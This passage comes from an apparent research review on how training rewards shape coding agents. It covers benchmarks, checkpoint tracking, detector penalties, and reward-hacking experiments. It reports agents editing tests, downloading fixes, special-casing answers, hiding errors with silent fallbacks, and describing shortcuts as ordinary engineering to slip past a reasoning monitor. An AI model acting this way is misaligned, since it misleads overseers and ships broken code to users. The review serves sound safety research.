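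The growth in verbosity is more convincing, since it came mostly from duplication. Orlanski and colleagues describe human code as staying flat over time, but about two thirds of the human projects became more verbose too. The difference is mainly one of speed. In the later version, with 473 human projects, verbosity rose by 0.0144 per stage for agents and by 0.0022 per sampled commit for people. (A stage always adds features, while the time between two sampled commits could contain a small fix or months of work.)

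Neither measure strongly predicts whether the next extension will succeed. Erosion had almost no correlation with the pass rate at the next stage (−0.02) and a weak one with that stage's cost (0.17). The program's length predicted both better (−0.21 and 0.50). If the same is true in training, a reward that also tested the next feature would do little to discourage erosion.

The researchers also tried a prompt that told agents to avoid needless try-catch blocks, heavy nesting and oversized functions. It cut verbosity at the first stage by about a third in both models they tested, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3 Codex. After that, quality declined at about the same rate as without the prompt, and pass rates did not consistently improve. GPT-5.4 also cost 47.9% more per run with the prompt.

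The amount of effort a model uses can matter as much as the prompt. The *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard run by Snorkel AI, one of the project's funders, lists Claude Opus 5.5 with an erosion of 0.70 at medium effort and 0.50 at very high effort, which cost four times as much. The code written at very high effort was tidier but passed every test at slightly fewer stages, 12.8% compared with 14.3%. These figures are consistent with the concern that a length penalty could make code worse by discouraging effort. But GPT-6 Sol's erosion barely changed with effort, and nobody has published the penalties used to train either model.

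### FrontierCode: would a maintainer accept the change?

Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, define quality by the judgement of the people who maintain a project. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote 150 tasks for Cognition, and spent over 40 hours on each. The agent gets a short description of the task and the project's guidelines on testing and style. The graders then check six things:

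| What the graders check | How they check it |
|---|---|
| The change works | Run the maintainer's tests |
| The change works, when many designs are acceptable | Have a language model adapt the tests or the code to each other, then run the tests |
| The project still builds and meets its style rules | Run the project's own commands |
| The agent's tests are meaningful | Run them on the original code, where they must fail |
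| The change stays within scope | Limit which files and how many lines it may alter |
| The code is readable and follows the project's conventions | Have a judge model grade it against written criteria |

The maintainer marks some criteria as blockers, meaning they would refuse a patch that failed any one of them. A patch that fails a blocker scores zero. Any other patch scores the weighted share of the criteria it meets.

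In one task, the agent had to write a C++ function for printing warnings and use it throughout the project. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line and sent the rest straight to the error stream. The output is the same, but if a programmer later changes the function to write to a file, only the first line of each warning will go there. The maintainer made this a blocker.

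A patch that doesn't work also scores zero, so the overall score doesn't show how many failures were due to sloppiness. The score also doesn't count individual habits. A silent fallback lowers a patch's score only if a criterion covers it and the grader notices it.

For quality control, each task's author plays a lazy or dishonest programmer and tries to get a passing score with a wrong solution. The author then writes a valid solution that differs from the reference, to see whether the graders reject it unfairly, and four more solutions that should score across the range from 0 to 100%. Cognition's coding agent, Devin, also looks for ways to cheat, and a Cognition researcher reviews every task. A developer could use much of this procedure to check a training reward.

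Cognition claims that FrontierCode's false-positive rate, the share of wrong solutions its graders accept, is 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's. If SWE-Bench Pro accepted 20 of every 100 wrong solutions, FrontierCode would accept about four. Elsewhere in the announcement, however, the 81% refers to all misclassifications, including correct solutions that the graders reject, and the comparison is with "other leading benchmarks". Lu and colleagues say they analysed agents' attempts, but don't explain how they decided which solutions were wrong. They also keep the tasks private, which stops models from training on them but makes the claim hard for outsiders to check.

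Cognition also sells coding models and uses their FrontierCode scores to promote them. Pan and Baronio worked on both the benchmark and the SWE models. This doesn't mean that Cognition rigged the results, and the best model at launch was a competitor's, Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks. LLM Reference, a website that collects benchmark results, lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 54.6% on version 1.1 of the same subset. The version change could explain part of the difference. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, that version gives zero to any run flagged for unfair use of the internet, such as looking up the solution, and Cognition's leaderboard has since moved to version 2.0.

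### SWE Atlas: questions, tests and refactoring

*SWE Atlas*, from the data company Scale AI, covers work that bug-fixing benchmarks leave out. It has 124 tasks on answering questions about a codebase, 90 on writing new tests and 70 on refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does.

To answer a question, the agent usually has to run the software and report what it observed. A judge model then checks the answer against a rubric. For test writing, the agent's tests must pass on the working code and fail after the graders replace the relevant code with a stub that does nothing. Refactoring tasks combine ordinary tests with a rubric that covers, for example, whether the agent removed the old code.

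GPT-5.4 passed 43.5% of all tasks on average and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 41.9%, both in their own companies' harnesses. Each model solved only 29.2% of tasks in all three attempts. The refactoring results show most clearly what tests miss. Every model would pass 60 to 80% of those tasks on tests alone, but their rubric pass rates were about 15 to 40 percentage points lower. In one task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to replace an old two-step method with a new one and delete the code no longer needed, but it added the new method and left the old code beside it.

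In one test-writing task, the stub replaced a function that processes email with `return 0`. GPT-5.4 had tested the function on already-seen messages, for which the correct result is also 0, so its test passed on the stub. An agent that writes both the code and the tests could easily miss its own silent fallback in the same way. Scale AI found a broader pattern of tests that cover a function's expected uses but have checks too weak to detect when it breaks.

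A judge model applies the rubrics, and Scale AI advises developers to compare scores only when the same judge assigned them. The tasks are public, so future models may train on them or on similar rubrics. Scale AI found no clear sign that the models it tested had memorised the solutions.

### Why the scores don't identify a cause

Models on a leaderboard differ in more than their rewards, and the harness alone may have a large effect. On SWE Atlas's refactoring tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 48.6% in Claude Code and 38.6% in a minimal harness whose only tool is the command line. On test-writing tasks, it scored higher in the minimal harness (43.3%) than in Claude Code (38.5%), so some of the variation between harnesses is probably chance.

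SlopCodeBench's curves rise as a model builds on its own code. The model's weights stay the same from the first stage of a problem to the last, so the rise can't come from reinforcement learning between stages. Earlier training that rewarded solving one task at a time might have produced this behaviour, but a model that had never been through reinforcement learning might show the same curve.

Composer 2 comes closest to a before-and-after comparison, because Orlanski and colleagues also tested Kimi K2.5, the model that Cursor started from:

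| | Kimi K2.5, in three harnesses | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stages where the core tests passed | 29.6–39.8% | 52.6% |
| Erosion | 0.71–0.72 | 0.72 |
| Verbosity | 0.43–0.46 | 0.45 |

Cursor's training seems to have made the model much more capable while leaving its code about as sloppy by these measures. This is only weak evidence against the idea that Cursor's reward made the code more verbose or eroded, because the harnesses differ and Cursor rewarded both brevity and good style, which could have had opposite effects. Kimi K2.5 was also a finished model, so any habits from Moonshot AI's own reinforcement learning would appear in both columns. Neither measure counts reasoning in comments, the habit that Cursor reported.

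### Tracking a habit during training

Developers can learn much more than outsiders, because they can save copies of the model throughout training. These copies are also called checkpoints. To look for a reward artifact such as the silent fallback, they could do the following:

1. Choose several hundred tasks that the model won't train on and where the habit could occur, such as tasks that call a database. Keep the prompts and the harness fixed.
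2. Run the model on these tasks before reinforcement learning, then run each saved copy on the same tasks.
3. Count the patches that contain the habit, and record the pass rate. For inline imports, a program that parses the code can do most of the counting.
4. Read a random sample of complete rollouts from each copy, including some in which the program found nothing.

Developers need enough patches from each copy to rule out chance. Suppose silent fallbacks rise from 5% of patches to 8%. With 200 patches from each copy, chance typically moves the difference by about 2.5 percentage points, so the rise could easily be luck. With 1,000 patches from each, chance typically moves it by about 1.1 points.

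Developers should also compare passing and failing rollouts of the same task, since a test-based reward strengthens a habit only if it is more common among those that pass. They already have these rollouts from training, so this check costs little and may give a warning before the habit has spread. Together, the counts can narrow down the cause:

| What the counts show | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
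| The habit is as common before reinforcement learning as after | The model learned it earlier, and the reward neither encouraged nor removed it |
| The habit becomes more common, and passing rollouts show it more often than failing ones | The tests reward it |
| The habit becomes more common, but passing and failing rollouts show it equally often | Another part of the reward favours it, such as a length penalty or a judge, or it spread from other tasks |
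| The habit jumps when the developers change the training tasks or the harness | The change caused it |

Reading rollouts can reveal habits that nobody thought to count. For example, nobody would have written a counter for reasoning in code comments before seeing an agent put it there. An agent's reasoning may also suggest why it did something, such as when the agent writes that a handler will keep the tests from crashing.

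### When the detector becomes a penalty

Even a good detector makes many mistakes when the habit is rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patches contain a silent fallback. A detector with 90% recall finds 90 of them, but with a 5% false-positive rate it also wrongly flags 45 of the 900 clean patches.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent fallback | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean | 45 | 855 | 900 |
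| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

A third of the flags are wrong, and that share grows as fallbacks become rarer. With only 10 fallbacks in 1,000 patches, the detector would flag 9 of them and about 50 clean patches.

These errors are manageable if developers only want to count. The detector flags 13.5% of patches, and the true share is

$$\frac{0.135 - 0.05}{0.90 - 0.05} = 0.10$$

This correction works as long as the two error rates stay the same. They may change as the agent's style changes, so developers should remeasure them during training by reading some flagged and unflagged patches.

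Suppose the developers subtract 0.1 from the reward of every flagged patch. On average, a patch with a fallback loses 0.09 and a clean one loses 0.005. In the earlier database example, the fallback gained 0.04 by passing more tests, so clean code now earns 0.045 more on average. If the detector's mistakes were random, the penalty would discourage fallbacks.

But the mistakes are unlikely to be random. A detector that looks for exception handlers will mostly raise false alarms about legitimate ones, such as a handler that uses the documented defaults when an optional settings file is missing. If 90 of the 900 clean patches contain a legitimate handler and all 45 false alarms are among them, half of those 90 patches get the penalty. Unless a test runs without the settings file, the agent may learn to leave the handler out, and the program will crash for users who don't have the file. GRPO would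 magnify these mistaken penalties whenever a whole group passes.

The 10 fallbacks that the detector misses are a bigger problem. Suppose they don't use a handler at all. The code first checks whether the database is connected, and returns 0 if it isn't. The detector never flags this version, so it keeps its gain of 0.04 and earns 0.045 more than clean code on average. A fallback that uses a handler, which the detector always flags, earns 0.055 less. Training will therefore replace one kind of fallback with the other. After a while, 1,000 patches might contain 5 fallbacks with handlers and 80 with connection checks:

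| | Before the penalty | After training with it |
|---|---|---|
| Patches flagged | 135 | 51 |
| Patches with a silent fallback | 100 | 85 |

The developers would see flags drop by more than 60% and might conclude that they had nearly solved the problem, even though fallbacks had dropped by only 15%. The Qwen team's figures on cheating have the same weakness because they came from the team's own monitor.

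The developers could improve on this by running each flagged patch with the database disconnected and penalizing it only if the function hides the failure. This would spare most of the legitimate handlers and require 135 extra runs instead of 1,000. It wouldn't find the connection checks unless the developers also ran a random sample of the unflagged patches.

Reading unflagged patches would also expose them. Someone who read 60 chosen at random would have about an even chance of finding no fallbacks before the penalty, but would find about five after training with it.

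## Experiments that change only the reward or the training environment

Counting a habit at several points in training shows when it spreads, but to show that the reward causes it, researchers have to train the same model more than once and change only the reward. Ke, Zhan and their colleagues did this for over-editing, and Cognition may have done it when it tested its length penalty. Other teams have run similar experiments on slow programs and on outright cheating. Some have kept the reward formula and repaired the training tasks instead.

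### Tests too small to catch slow programs

In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) trained models on competitive programming problems, where a program has to be fast as well as correct. Suppose a problem asks how many pairs of prices in a list add up to a given total. The simplest program checks every pair. With 250 prices, there are about 31,000 pairs, and the program finishes almost instantly. With 250,000 prices, there are about 31 billion pairs, and it runs out of time. A faster program keeps a tally of the prices it has seen and, for each new price, looks up the amount needed to reach the total. This program is easier to get wrong, for instance by pairing a price with itself.

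The reward depended only on tests below a size limit:

$$R_k = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the program passes every test with fewer than } 10^k \text{ characters of input} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The researchers used five rewards with limits from 100 characters to a million, and a sixth that counted every test. They started with two models, one of 32 billion parameters and one of 7 billion, neither of which had been through reinforcement learning. For each reward, they trained a separate copy of each model from the same starting point and on the same problems. Then they graded all the copies on LiveCodeBench with its full set of tests.

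The 32-billion-parameter model produced these results on hard problems, averaged over three training runs for each reward:

| Outcome | Trained with tests up to 1,000 characters | Trained with all tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ran out of time or memory | 17.3% | 8.7% |
| Gave a wrong answer or crashed | 37.5% | 49.0% |

The wider tests halved the number of slow programs, but the model made more mistakes. Across all of LiveCodeBench, the two versions solved 61.7% and 61.6% of problems. The same trade-off appeared when the model could run Python while solving a problem and when it worked as an agent in a terminal.

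These results are strong evidence that the reward affects how often a model writes slow code. After 400 training steps, the six copies behaved almost identically. By step 3,600 they had spread out in order of their size limits, and by step 6,400 they were further apart. Repeated runs with the same reward differed much less than runs with different rewards.

A program that runs out of time may also contain an undetected bug. When Zheng and colleagues gave the slow programs 100 times as long to run, between 16% and 40% of them passed every test. They used a judge model to examine most of the rest and reclassified 5% to 32% of the slow programs as incorrect, but the trade-off remained.

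Adding more tests doesn't help if they all check the same easy conditions. An older set of training problems had more tests per problem than a newer one, but few large inputs. A model trained on the older set ran out of time or memory on 28.9% of hard problems, compared with 15.8% for a model trained on the newer set. Similarly, if the database works in every test, a thousand tests would be no better than ten at discouraging code that silently falls back when the database fails.

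Partial credit didn't help either. The researchers tried giving a sixth of the reward for each size limit that a program satisfied, and the model ended up with the same trade-off. They think this is because partial credit still doesn't show why a program failed.

They had more success with arithmetic on the trained models' weights. If $\theta_{\text{loose}}$ are the weights after training with small tests and $\theta_{\text{strict}}$ the weights after training with all tests, then

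$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{strict}} + \beta\,(\theta_{\text{strict}} - \theta_{\text{loose}})$$

moves the model further in the direction that made its programs faster, without more training. With $\beta = 1$, its programs ran 1.14 times as fast on average on the 141 problems that both it and the strict model solved. On problems where the strict model's program took over a second, they ran 1.30 times as fast. The new model also gave more wrong answers on hard problems, and much larger values of $\beta$ produced unusable output.

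Developers could try the same method on silent fallbacks. They would train one copy with a database that always works and another with tests that disconnect the database, then extrapolate from the first copy's weights past the second's. The difference in weights might also affect other behavior, just as the direction that made programs faster also made them less accurate. Zheng and colleagues tested the method only on competitive programming.

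### Penalising a shortcut or removing it

Developers can respond to reward hacking by penalising the attempt or by repairing the task so that the shortcut no longer works. *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (Lu, Mao and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Tencent, compared these approaches in 20 training runs. The runs trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on 256 small Python projects with deliberate weaknesses, such as tests that the agent could edit or expected answers that it could read. An attempt counted as cheating if it passed the project's tests but failed a separate check that the training never used.

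The main runs lasted 160 steps. Afterwards, each model tried 120 new tasks whose weaknesses had not been repaired:

| How the developers responded to suspicious attempts | Cheating during training | Cheating on new tasks | New tasks solved honestly at least once in eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did nothing | 36.9% | 83.0% | 21.7% |
| Penalised them, using a monitor that read the code and the reasoning | 39.6% | 86.9% | 24.2% |
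| Penalised them, using a monitor that read only the code | 0.25% | 0.0% | 39.2% |
| Penalised them, using automatic checks on edits and execution | 0.14% | 0.0% | 38.3% |
| Left them out of the training update | 0.23% | 0.1% | 40.0% |
| Removed the whole task from training | 44.6% | 89.4% | 21.7% |
| Repaired the task | 0.06% | 0.0% | 46.7% |

When the monitor could read the model's reasoning, the model learned to describe its shortcuts as ordinary engineering, and after step 67 the monitor caught fewer than 1% of them. Hiding the reasoning and comments from the monitor prevented this, but the monitor then flagged 5.6% of valid solutions. Since cheating had become rare, it penalised about 86 honest attempts for every real shortcut it caught. The automatic checks replayed each program under a time limit, so they also flagged correct programs that were too slow.

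Removing suspicious tasks failed for a different reason. With 16 attempts at each task, one false alarm was enough to remove it, and by step 55 only five of the 256 tasks were left.

The repair method leaves the reward for the suspicious attempt unchanged. A second model, with 32 billion parameters, proposes a change to the task's files or tests. The change takes effect in later steps only if it passes three checks: the task's requirements must stay the same, the suspicious program must now fail, and known good solutions must still pass. If the suspicious program was valid, a sound repair can't make it fail while the other valid solutions pass. In two of the runs, false alarms led to 448 attempted repairs, and the checks rejected all of them. Most repairs took little work because the system could copy a successful one to similar projects. In the run shown in the table, it needed only 11 original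 repairs.

Some shortcuts come from weak tests rather than exposed files. In a separate experiment with 32 tasks, Lu and colleagues closed the other loopholes and left only two or three test cases per task. On one task, the right answer was 1 for both published examples, 3 and 7. The model wrote a program that returned 1 for every number that is one less than a power of two, which is wrong for 15. To catch such programs, the system generated new inputs, found those on which passing attempts disagreed, and added tests for them. Cheating during training fell from 22.3% to 2.1%.

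The timing of the repairs also mattered. In one run, the researchers began repairing tasks only after the model had learned to cheat. Cheating on the repaired training tasks fell from 88.3% to zero within two steps, but the model still cheated in 85.7% of its attempts on new, unrepaired tasks. It had apparently learned only that cheating no longer worked on those projects. If silent fallbacks behave the same way, a developer who fixes the tests late in training could see the fallbacks disappear from the training tasks while they remain common in users' code.

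The advantage of repair over penalties is less certain than it appears in the table. Lu and colleagues ran each condition once, with the same random seed, so the 20 runs are mostly different experiments rather than repeats. Their statistical tests account for chance in the choice of evaluation tasks but not in training. When they delayed each repair by 50 steps, the model solved 39.2% of new tasks honestly, the same as with one of the penalties, although cheating stayed near zero. Either the delay reduced the number of honest solutions or results vary a lot between runs. They had also fine-tuned the starting model on 3,000 examples of cheating, which may have made cheating spread faster. All the tasks were in Python, and the model submitted its edits in a single turn.

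### Faulty rewards in ordinary projects

*LEGO-RL*, a paper by researchers at Huawei and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, describes failures that appeared without anyone planting them. The team trained a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters on tasks from real code repositories, using tests as the only reward. It recorded six ways in which that reward went wrong:

| Failure | Rate before the defences | Defence |
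|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the repository's history | 4.6–20.5% | Reduce the history to a single entry while the agent works |
| The agent downloads the published fix | 1.9% | Block outside connections with a firewall that the agent can't change |
| The agent edits the tests | 2.4–19.4% | Withhold the tests until grading and undo any changes to them |
| The grader applies the correct fix itself | 2.5% | Remove the affected tasks |
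| The grader needs the internet | Not measured separately | Package everything that grading requires |
| The project is only partly built | Not measured separately | Report a setup failure instead of giving zero reward |

The 2.5% is a share of the tasks inspected, so it isn't directly comparable with the rates for the agent's behaviour. The table also shows how common the failures were only before the defences, so it doesn't show how well each defence worked.

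In the last three rows, the agent does nothing wrong, but the reward no longer depends on its work. If the grader applies the correct fix, every attempt passes. With a test-only reward, the model learns nothing from such a group, and the fault only wastes computing power. A length penalty, however, would favour the shortest attempt, even if the agent changed no code. If the project is half-built and every attempt fails, a length penalty could reward giving up in the same way.

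For the same reason, *LEGO-RL* leaves out attempts that end because of an infrastructure failure, which made up 2.4% to 7.1% of the total, depending on the harness. It keeps attempts that reach the limit on turns or tokens, as Cursor does with overlong rollouts.

The team also trained the same starting model in three different harnesses, with the same tasks and context limit. The average response grew from 43,500 to 90,900 tokens in OpenHands, an open-source harness, but only from about 41,000 to 51,000 in Claude Code. The harness may therefore determine how strongly a habit grows even if the reward stays the same. However, each harness had only one run, so some of the difference could be luck.

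Much of the growth in OpenHands came from extra turns. After training, the agent reread a file it had changed in 98.1% of attempts, up from 73.6%, and the number of files it examined before its first edit rose from 3.5 to 6.9. On the evaluation tasks, the share of attempts that used up their budget repeating the same actions rose from 1.6% to 5.4%. These changes resemble the excessive checking and looping that Cognition saw in SWE-1.6 Preview, which also seems to have had no length penalty. However, the agent in *LEGO-RL* solved more problems after training, so some of the extra checking was probably worthwhile.

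### Ordinary training and exploitable tasks

A model might cheat more after reinforcement learning because the tasks rewarded cheating or because of coding practice in general. Coding practice alone doesn't explain the cheating in the Tencent runs. Before reinforcement learning, the model cheated on none of the new tasks. After practising on the weak projects, it cheated in 83.0% of its attempts, and after practising on the same projects with repairs, it cheated in none.

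Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on coding tasks that could all be exploited. They then tested it on Impossible-LiveCodeBench, where the tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating or by writing special cases for the tests. The hacking rate rose from 3% before this training to 38% after.

They also trained on ordinary bug-fixing tasks from a collection called SWE-smith, which nobody had deliberately made exploitable. After training on exploitable tasks, one of their models lied more often on MASK, a test that pressures a model to say something it believes is false. But lying also rose after training on the ordinary tasks, so the opportunity to cheat probably doesn't explain the whole increase.

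Khursheed and colleagues mainly wanted to see whether rules taught in advance would keep a model from learning to hack. Before the coding tasks, they trained versions of gpt-oss-20b to follow a written constitution that included a rule against gaming evaluations, but these versions still learned to hack. Mixing questions about the constitution into training, including some about not gaming a metric, didn't reduce hacking on the impossible tasks, even though the questions made up about a quarter of each training step. The researchers note that the questions were single-turn conversations, unlike the coding tasks.

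This may be a warning for developers who want to teach coding standards in conversation. A model could explain why a function shouldn't hide errors and still write fallbacks in a harness where they earn reward.

### How far this applies to milder habits

Slow programs are the best evidence that these results extend beyond cheating. The simple program for counting pairs of prices is an honest attempt, and it became more common when the tests couldn't distinguish it from a better one. The experiments on over-editing also support this conclusion.

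But the pressure towards a mild habit is usually much weaker. On the hardest projects in the Tencent experiment, at most 6% of the model's initial attempts succeeded, so a shortcut that always passed would have raised the average reward by at least 0.94. In the earlier database example, a silent fallback raised it by 0.04. If the two habits started out equally common, the push towards the shortcut would be more than 20 times as strong. So an experiment in which cheating appears within 100 steps may be far too short to detect a growing preference for fallbacks.

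Results on how habits spread are also mixed. After training on exploitable tasks, gpt-oss-20b hacked much more on Impossible-LiveCodeBench but only slightly more on Impossible-SWEbench, which uses bugs from real projects. In the Tencent experiment, the model trained without repairs exploited about half of the tasks with one unfamiliar kind of leak and none of those with another. A model that learned to hide errors in database code might or might not do the same in payment code, so developers would have to measure both.

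The remedies work for only some habits. Repair makes the bad program fail while good ones still pass, so it can deal with habits that affect what the program does, such as silent fallbacks. But writing reasoning into comments and needlessly rewriting working lines don't change the program's behaviour, so no additional test of its output can detect them. To discourage these habits, developers have to grade the text of the code or the size of the edit, and accept that the grader will sometimes penalise good work.
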